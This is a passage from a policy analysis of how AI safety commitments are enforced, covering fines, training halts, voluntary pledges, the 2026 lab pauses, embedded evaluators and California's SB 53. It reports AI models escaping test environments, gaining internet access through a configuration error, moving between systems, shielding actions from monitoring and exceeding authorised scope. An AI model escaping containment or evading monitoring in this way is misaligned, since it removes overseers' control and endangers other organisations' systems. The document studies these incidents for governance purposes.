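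Most of the orders also concerned how the company had obtained or kept its data. That reasoning would not cover a dangerous model trained entirely on lawful data. Kaminski describes an argument by the legal scholar Christina Lee that the FTC has been using two different remedies. One takes away the benefit of unlawful data, and the other resembles a product recall. The order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition unfairly, is an example of the second. A recall does not require proof that the maker did anything wrong, only "a pattern of hazardous defect" in normal or foreseeable use. This is closer to what an enforcer would want for a risky AI model. However, it takes several failures to establish a pattern, so recalls suit frequent small harms better than a single catastrophe.

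Deleting a model may also be disproportionate. Wilf-Townsend says that the FTC has in effect applied a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a little unlawful data condemns the whole model. He would have courts consider how much of the model's value comes from that data, how culpable the company was, how the hardships balance, and whether a milder remedy such as filtering or further training would work. In an earlier paper, *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), he gave the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI as a case in which deletion would probably be disproportionate. His objection is weaker when the whole model is dangerous, since the danger does not come from a small and separable part of the data. Lee's objection, which applies in both cases, is that many businesses may have built products on the model, and deletion would hurt them although they had done nothing wrong. She accepts that an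 egregious offence or a great potential harm could justify deletion.

Even a settled order may not last. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review all its final orders and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation" (Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*). That December the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool wrote customer reviews. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do, while still pursuing companies that make false claims about them. The FTC therefore seems unlikely to order a company to delete a model because its abilities are dangerous.

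Deleting a model is costly for a frontier developer even without a fine. If renting an H100 chip costs $2 an hour (an assumption made only for this example), running 30,000 chips for 94 days costs about $135 million. The hypothetical company would have to spend roughly that much on chips to replace its finished model, and it would also lose three months. But if the company keeps its data and code, it can train the model again, so a deletion order would need to be combined with conditions on future training runs.

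### How large a fine must be

A developer that cares only about money will compare what it gains from a violation with what it expects to lose. Let G be the gain, p the probability that an enforcer detects and proves the violation, and F the fine. On average the developer expects to pay p × F, so the fine deters the violation when

p × F ≥ G

The gain is how much better off the violator is than if it had obeyed the rule. For the hypothetical company, that might be the value of releasing its model before a competitor, plus the cost of the safeguards it skipped. Suppose the company has a yearly turnover of $20 billion, the violation is worth $2 billion to it, and the chance of detection is one half. The fine must then be at least $2 billion ÷ 0.5 = $4 billion, or 20 per cent of turnover.

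| Fine | Share of turnover | Largest gain it deters if p = 0.5 | Largest gain it deters if detection is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.005% | $500,000 | $1 million |
| $600 million | 3% | $300 million | $600 million |
| $4 billion | 20% | $2 billion | $4 billion |

The 3 per cent row uses the same type of cap as the EU's AI Act. Companies that ignore the Act's transparency rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In this example, better detection could not make up for so low a fine, because the company would still be $1.4 billion better off even if the enforcer caught every violation.

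The chance of detection matters a great deal when fines are not capped. A one-in-ten chance would raise the necessary fine to $20 billion, the company's annual turnover. A one-in-two chance may be optimistic for a violation that took place inside a laboratory and harmed nobody, since the enforcer would probably depend on an employee reporting it.

Making the company surrender its gain is not enough to deter it. If the hypothetical company had to give back the $2 billion whenever it was caught, it would still expect to keep $1 billion on average. The enforcer would have to add a $2 billion fine, bringing the total to the same $4 billion. American law can further limit how much profit an enforcer recovers. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), a case about the powers of the US securities regulator, the Supreme Court limited such awards to net profits, as an article on Mondaq explains.

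### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation. If customers leave or staff resign after a violation becomes public, the company loses money in addition to any fine. A $3.4 billion loss of business and a $600 million fine would together reach the necessary $4 billion. But a violation may do little damage to a company's reputation if its customers mainly care about how capable its models are.

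It also assumes a single fine. An enforcer may be able to fine each violation, or each day a violation continues, and the total then depends on how a court counts the violations or days. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant in the OpenAI case, and at that rate it would take 1.6 million violations to reach $4 billion. A fine of $1 million a day would take almost eleven years to reach the same total.

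Orders to stop can do more than fines of this size. If the $2 billion comes from releasing a model early, an order that delays the release may remove most of the gain, whatever the statutory cap on fines. But an injunction issued after the release cannot restore a competitor's lead, and the company will already have part of its gain.

The most serious omission from the condition p × F ≥ G is that people can be mistaken about risk. The condition assumes that a developer knows it is breaking a rule and has worked out the odds. A larger fine would not have helped OpenAI's on-call staff understand the alert of 27 June, although it might have led the company to pay for better monitoring beforehand. For a mistaken developer, an inspection or an outside evaluation may be more useful than a higher fine.

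Higher fines could also reduce the probability of detection. A company that expects a $4 billion fine has a strong reason to keep ambiguous results out of its own reports. If these omissions cut the probability of detection from one half to one quarter, the necessary fine would double to $8 billion. Lower fines for violations that companies promptly report themselves would reduce this problem.

### Harms larger than the developer can pay

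All these calculations assume that the developer can pay. AI Safety Fundamentals notes that a liable company can pay no more than it has, and pays only after the damage is done, so liability might not prevent massive and irreversible harm.

Suppose that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and that its developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay at most 1 per cent of $50 billion, or $500 million. If a safeguard costing $2 billion would remove the danger, society would gain a net $8 billion, but the developer would be $1.5 billion worse off. Raising the legal penalty to $100 billion or $1 trillion would not change the developer's incentive, because it could still lose only $50 billion.

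The Air AI settlement also shows, on a small scale, how a company's ability to pay limits what a regulator can collect. The proposed order set a judgment of $18 million, but the FTC agreed to suspend most of it because the company and its operators could not pay. They will pay $50,000, less than 0.3 per cent of the total.

One response is to penalise the missing safeguard before any accident occurs. Skipping it saves the developer $2 billion, so with a detection probability of one half the fine must be $4 billion, which a company worth $50 billion can pay. This is the main financial argument for enforcing duties to take precautions, and it supports Anderljung and colleagues' view that a supervisory authority should be able to find and sanction non-compliance. But even a well-chosen fine will not deter some developers, because they are reckless or mistaken, so where the potential harm is irreversible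 the enforcer also needs the power to stop the run.

### Stopping a run on weak evidence

An enforcer that acts before harm will sometimes stop a harmless run. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 30,000 idle chips cost about $1.4 million a day, or $20 million for a two-week halt. The developer might reduce this loss by using the chips for other work, but the delay to its product could cost it far more. Users would also wait longer for any benefits of the model.

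Suppose that a halt costs $200 million in total and the available evidence suggests a 5 per cent chance that the run is dangerous. If the halt would avert the danger, it is worth its cost when a dangerous run would do at least $200 million ÷ 0.05 = $4 billion of damage. Weak evidence can therefore justify a halt if the possible harm is a catastrophe, but not if it is an ordinary product defect. However, nobody can measure the 5 per cent with any confidence. An enforcer that always acted at that level would stop nineteen harmless runs for each dangerous one, at a cost of $3.8 billion for the harmless ones alone. Anderljung and colleagues accept that there is a risk of overregulating and stifling innovation, and weigh it against the risk of moving too slowly for the pace of AI progress.

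The Rytr case shows how easily such enforcement can be challenged. The original order passed by three votes to two. According to Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy*, one of the dissenters pointed out that the complaint did not allege that anyone had actually posted a false review written with the tool. If an agency halted a developer's run, the developer could raise the same objection, that it was being punished for something that might never happen. The FTC could have waited for evidence of harm from fake reviews without much danger, but waiting is a much worse idea when the first harm could be a catastrophe.

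European competition law lets the European Commission act on incomplete evidence. The Commission can impose temporary measures during an investigation if it shows that an infringement is likely on first examination and that protection is urgent because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm. In June 2026 it used this power to make Meta restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* describes the burden of proof as fairly high and the power as rarely used.

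The test would suit a risky training run well, but the procedure might be too slow. The Commission opened its formal investigation of Meta in December 2025, about six months before the decision, while the hypothetical run takes only 94 days. An enforcer would need the power to order a halt within days, and limiting the halt to a short period could protect the developer. The enforcer might order a two-week pause based on a single test result, but need stronger evidence to extend it. Deletion should require the strongest evidence, because reversing it would mean repeating the training.

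### Starting with persuasion

Many regulators would first try something milder than an order. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should normally start with persuasion and escalate only if the company does not comply. They arranged the available measures in a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the top, its permanent loss. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

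Persuasion takes few resources, and many companies will comply once someone explains the problem. Punishing a company that is willing to cooperate may also make it defensive and less open with information. But the approach depends on the threat of a serious penalty at the top of the pyramid, since a company that doesn't expect one can ignore polite requests. This is a weakness for compute-based rules because, without a licence to revoke, the regulator must rely on a large fine, a halt or withdrawal from the market.

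The EU's AI Office has followed the first steps of such a sequence. It began with informal discussions with providers about compliance. When more than 30 companies neither took part nor published the required summaries of their training data, it issued the binding requests of August 2026, Mondaq reports. If the answers to a request are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself. According to Help Net Security, it can also demand corrective steps and issue fines. Gradual escalation suits a missing summary because the company can still publish it, and a delay of a few months does little harm.

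Responsive regulation is a poor fit for the hypothetical company, whose run has about 31 days left. If the enforcer sends a letter and allows two weeks for a reply, then sends a formal demand and allows another two weeks, about three days of the run will remain. The weights will have spent those four weeks on a cluster without the promised isolation. Responsive regulation depends on the regulator being able to learn from a company's first response and react to it, but an irreversible accident may leave no chance to do so.

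The approach can still work if the enforcer separates containment from punishment. It would first order the company to pause the run and secure the weights, before deciding who was at fault. It could then use persuasion for everything else, such as finding out why the managers ignored the result and agreeing on better procedures. Fines would be saved for a company that resisted. Violations with no plausible route to irreversible harm, such as a late notification, would still start with a letter.

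The enforcer could make the first step faster by relying on the company's own safety framework, since an order to halt would only hold the company to its promise. But if enforcers did this regularly, companies would have one more reason to keep their commitments vague, unless the rules also required precise commitments.

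## Enforcement by norms: commitments, publicity and voluntary pauses

Suppose no statute backs the hypothetical company's promise to halt training, and no agency can order a halt. The promise can still constrain the managers if outsiders can tell what would break it, someone can find out whether it has been broken, and enough people would then penalize the company. Without any legal authority, staff can resign or talk to the press, customers can leave, investors can sell, and rivals can advertise that they kept the same promise.

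The expected cost of breaking a promise is roughly

c × d × L

Here c is the chance that outsiders would agree that the conduct broke the promise, d is the chance that they learn of the conduct, and L is what their reaction would cost the company. The hypothetical company would gain $2 billion by breaking its promise. If c and d are both one half and the reaction would cost $4 billion, the company expects to lose only $1 billion, so breaking the promise is profitable. The reaction would have to cost $8 billion, or 40 per cent of yearly turnover, to cancel the gain. If outsiders cannot learn of the conduct, d is close to zero and L hardly matters. The formula leaves out managers who keep a promise because they believe in it.

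### How well companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple was lowest with 13.

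These scores measure disclosure more than conduct, so the 53 per cent is best read as a rough measure of how much an outsider could confirm. The researchers gave a company zero wherever they found no public evidence, although most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything. They also gave 14 companies the full score for marking AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because those companies made no models that produce either.

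Scores varied widely between commitments. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.) Companies have some reason to be secretive about security, since full disclosure could help a thief. But at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

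Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe AI development, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Peer pressure may explain some of this gap, but the members are also the large developers that the commitments fitted best. Wang and colleagues concede that some commitments made little sense for companies that barely develop models.

The study also gives some idea of c. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 76 per cent. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as a promise to empower "trust and safety teams". If two researchers using the same criteria disagree this often, a company accused of breaking such a promise will usually have a defence.

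At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. These companies probably had little to lose by not publishing one. Vagueness and secrecy cannot explain the failures, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

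Many of the frameworks that did appear are hard to hold companies to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria. The scores were low, which the researchers say may be natural in such a young field. A more serious finding is that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that outsiders review whether companies follow their frameworks, and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews.

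### Promises that companies can rewrite

A company can also change a promise before breaking it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigns safety levels to models according to how dangerous they might be. In 2023 the company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current policy lacked the detailed level 4 warning tests promised in the original. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4.

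Obsolete could make the comparison because Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online. This is a real check, but its only known consequence for Anthropic was an unflattering article.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this change is that if only the careful companies stop, the careless ones take the lead. But a pledge on these terms does not bind a company in a close race, when it has the strongest reason to skip a safeguard.

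Outsiders could see that Anthropic had changed the pledge, but they could not have judged whether the company was keeping the old one, because only insiders knew the test results and the state of the safeguards. California's SB 53 does not fill this gap, because it lets developers write frameworks with no promise to pause.

### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models that OpenAI meant to deploy.

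OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that popular web software uses. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that the weaknesses let agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

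The repairs were clearly useful, but outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had kept to the pause. According to the Associated Press, the company had said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself decided when that condition was met. It announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A cloud provider's records would not have shown whether training had resumed either, because chip activity does not reliably distinguish training from other work. Only a member of staff could have exposed a secret restart. If one had, OpenAI might have faced considerable public embarrassment, since fifteen state attorneys general were already asking it about its safeguards.

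On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, which had analysed the Hugging Face attack, reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's safeguards during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

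Anthropic's pause was even harder to check. The company disclosed in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic decided which environments counted as higher-risk, so an outsider would have needed its internal list to identify a breach. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is investigating incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. That investigation might reveal a breach of the pause afterwards, but the penalty would again be bad publicity.

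The other act of restraint was OpenAI's reported decision to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Releasing it anyway would have risked a repeat of the summer's incidents, this time on customers' systems. The decision is much easier to verify than a training pause because customers can see at once whether a model has been released, although they cannot see whether the company's staff continue to use it.

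The pauses show that companies will accept a modest delay to fix a problem, but not that they would give up a valuable model for good. At the chip price assumed earlier, leaving 30,000 chips idle for 11 days costs about $16 million. OpenAI's real costs were probably higher, but a short pause still costs far less than the $2 billion at stake in the hypothetical case.

### Evaluators inside the companies

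Companies can make such promises checkable by giving outsiders access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay whose title echoes the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the essay's central pledge that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access at his company.

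Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting evaluators, which puts a company at little competitive disadvantage, but it did not commit to slowing down unilaterally.

Both companies have acted on the pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in Mowshowitz's fuller account, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

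| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to the pledge | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems |
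| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What staff say | No special rule announced | Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

OpenAI's other arrangements are even narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

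Mowshowitz concludes that the programme is welcome but does not meet Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

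The critics are right on the published terms, because an employee does not need a colleague's name on a list before discussing work with them. But they could measure OpenAI against its pledge only because Altman had used a fairly specific phrase, Anthropic had offered a point of comparison, and Apollo had negotiated the right to disclose the limits on its work. So far, criticism is the only known penalty OpenAI has faced for the shortfall.

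Gyges doubts that even Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that hosts staff from AI laboratories. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time. Gyges's comparison with accountants is fair, and he is right that METR cannot do what a bank regulator does. But he wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which let METR publish without a veto. That right makes it more likely that outsiders will hear of a broken promise, although METR cannot impose a penalty for one.

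Funding raises a further doubt about evaluators' independence. In September Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding such work. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the company considers pooled or government funding better than paying the evaluator itself. Tom's Guide reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and cites an open letter in which evaluators argue against significant commercial ties of this kind.

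Evaluators depend on staff who will talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI may have discouraged some. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, describes OpenAI's dismissal of three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who believe Balesni's account will be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

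### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, and bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Each will also appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed.

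*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary, and Formosa Deportiva reports that Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet and set standards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

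The evaluators' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four measures requires publication. Outsiders might therefore never know whether a company kept or broke the Accord. The Accord sets no penalty for a breach, though a discovered one might annoy the White House, which could matter to a company that wants government contracts or export licences.

Since October, Anthropic and OpenAI have both presented their evaluators as fulfilling the Accord, though both had promised evaluators 17 days before they signed it. The Accord is also easier for OpenAI to keep than Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's new programme plausibly satisfies the Accord, and he notes that the company cited the Accord without mentioning the pledge. A company can use a weak promise shared by the whole industry as an excuse for dropping a stronger one of its own. The arrangements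 at Anthropic and OpenAI do not show whether Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have kept the Accord.

The Accord may yet lead to binding rules, since its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal task force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, or by about 1 February 2027. The signatories therefore have a reason to show by then that voluntary measures work.

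### What norms can do that laws cannot

Companies can act on a norm faster than courts can enforce a statute. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks, whereas California sued four months after the July attack and is still waiting for a ruling. For a 94-day training run, a halt the developer starts itself may be the only one that comes in time.

The developer also knows most about what could go wrong. Apollo's project examines whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer's controls, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. A legislature would struggle to write a rule about this before anyone had tried to measure it. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies test different approaches and use the same one in several countries. Voluntary practices can later become law, as safety frameworks did in California. Norms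 also apply to a developer below every compute threshold if it has made a promise or people expect something of it.

The disadvantage is that the company usually judges its own compliance and may be under pressure to judge leniently. Amodei called for a slower pace in September. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists new top models on 9 November and, a day later, the start of presentations to investors before a planned public share sale. Amodei attached no number to "slower", and the company might otherwise have released the models sooner, so nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether it had kept its word. New shareholders could punish a broken safety promise, though many will be more interested in revenue.

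Competition can also raise standards, as when Altman promised to match Amodei's pledge, or lower them, as when Anthropic changed its policy in February. Companies can match each other's commitments more easily when they have few rivals to watch, but each must still believe that the others are keeping their word.

### Norms or fear of the law

The companies that paused in 2026 may have acted because they expected lawsuits, rather than because staff, customers and rivals expected them to pause. If so, the pauses are weaker evidence for norms. The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, two weeks before news of the first pause. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the whole industry by early October, and California issued a subpoena that month. A company that expects to defend itself in court has a strong reason to want proof that it stopped and made repairs.

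California's lawsuit cannot have prompted OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors. The state sued on 16 November, the day OpenAI announced the assessors, but Transluce had published its own announcement three days earlier, and OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising contracts. The subpoena, or the expectation of a lawsuit, could still have played a part.

Self-protection is another possible motive. A company whose agents keep escaping has good reason to stop and repair its systems, if only because the agents might damage those systems. OpenAI might have paused in September even if nobody had expected it to and no prosecutor had been watching. Self-protection may also explain the shelved release, because customers do not want a model that exceeds its instructions.

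The evaluator pledges are better evidence that norms had some effect. No law required employee-like access, and Altman offered it after a rival had. But his company then delivered less than he had promised, so the norm seems to have prompted the pledge without securing full compliance.

Internal records would help to separate the motives. Norms or self-protection would be the better explanation if safety staff asked for the pauses and the lawyers joined the discussion later, whereas a proposal from the lawyers would point to fear of liability. California's lawsuit may make such records public. It would also help to know whether companies with no investigation to fear made similar pauses, but there may be few such companies because the federal inquiry covers the industry.

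OpenAI's later behaviour will provide another test of its motives. If Apollo's four months began in mid-November, they will end in about March 2027. If OpenAI extends the project with wider access after the legal pressure has eased, that would be hard to explain as a defence against lawsuits. If it lets the project lapse once the case is settled or dismissed, fear of the law will look like the better explanation.

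## Enforcement by statute and lawsuit in the United States

When a statute backs a company's safety promise, the state can sue the company for breaking it. Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models, so enforcement falls mainly to the states, despite federal efforts to override their laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before New York's RAISE Act.

### Who must obey SB 53, and who can be fined

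SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can exceed the threshold without starting a new model. If the maker of the 400-billion-parameter model, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, used another 7 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.06 × 10^26 and SB 53 would apply.

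The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, has a stricter tier for large frontier developers, and affiliates' revenue counts towards the tier's $500 million threshold. The act defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. A small laboratory owned by a large technology company is therefore a large developer, but one in which that company holds only a minority stake probably is not.

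| | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes, with a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
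| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Pay a civil penalty under SB 53 for a violation | No | Yes, up to $1 million per violation |

The last row reflects a limit in SB 53's penalty clause, which names only large frontier developers, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has $400 million of revenue must report its incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if it fails to do so. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) refers more broadly to "companies" that fail to comply.

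Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists what a large developer can be fined for:

- failing to publish or send a document that the law requires
- making a statement that the law forbids
- failing to report an incident
- failing to comply with its own safety framework

Excessive risk is not on the list, so the state can punish a company for it only if the company also broke its framework, hid something or misled someone.

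Under SB 53, a company accused of making a misleading statement can argue in its defence that it spoke in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The law provides no such defence for failing to follow a framework. However, the fine depends on the severity of the violation, and an honest mistake would presumably count as less severe.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so hacked companies, customers and compliant rivals have no claim under this clause. Members of the public can report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but cannot make anyone act on the reports. Employees who suffer retaliation can bring their own lawsuits, though according to Regulatory Oversight they can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees.

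Outsiders will also struggle to pressure the attorney general, because much of the evidence stays confidential. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act, according to its official summary. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

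The penalty is small for companies of this size. The penalty clause gives no method for counting violations. The hypothetical company broke two commitments, to isolate the model and to monitor it continuously, so a court might find two violations and impose at most $2 million. If the court instead counted each of the 31 remaining days of training as a violation, the maximum would be $31 million, less than 2 per cent of the $2 billion the company stood to gain.

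California nearly had a stronger law, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) recounts, and set up the working group whose advice led to SB 53. SB 1047 would have capped the fine for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat at 10 per cent of the price of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For the trillion-parameter run, with its chip bill of about $135 million, those caps would have been $13.5 million and $40.5 million, both far below $2 billion. The greater loss was probably the attorney general's power to seek an injunction, which SB 1047 expressly granted and SB 53's penalty clause does not.

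### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a much harsher RAISE Act than the one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2025 bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The final version lowers the caps to $1 million and $3 million and drops the ban on deployment, and the attorney general brings the cases.

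The ban mattered more than the money because it would have made excessive risk itself a violation, whatever the company had promised. But it would have applied only at deployment, so the hypothetical company, which was still training its model, would not have broken it.

New York kept one feature that California lacks, a dedicated office for large frontier developers within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Staff who read these companies' filings all year should be more likely to notice a missing report than a prosecutor who relies on news coverage. The higher penalty cap for repeat violations also gives a company some reason to correct its procedures after a first case, though $3 million is still a minor expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

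Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. By comparing a company's conduct with its framework, an auditor might find a violation that no victim or whistleblower has reported. An audit done after a 94-day run ends cannot stop that run, but it could give the state a written finding by someone who had seen the test results. It would also test the framework's wording, because an auditor who cannot tell whether the company kept a promise will have to either report that or choose an interpretation.

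### The first dispute over a company's own rule

The question of wording arose within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, soon claimed that the release had broken the law. According to Fortune's report that month, the group argued that the framework required extra safeguards at this level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

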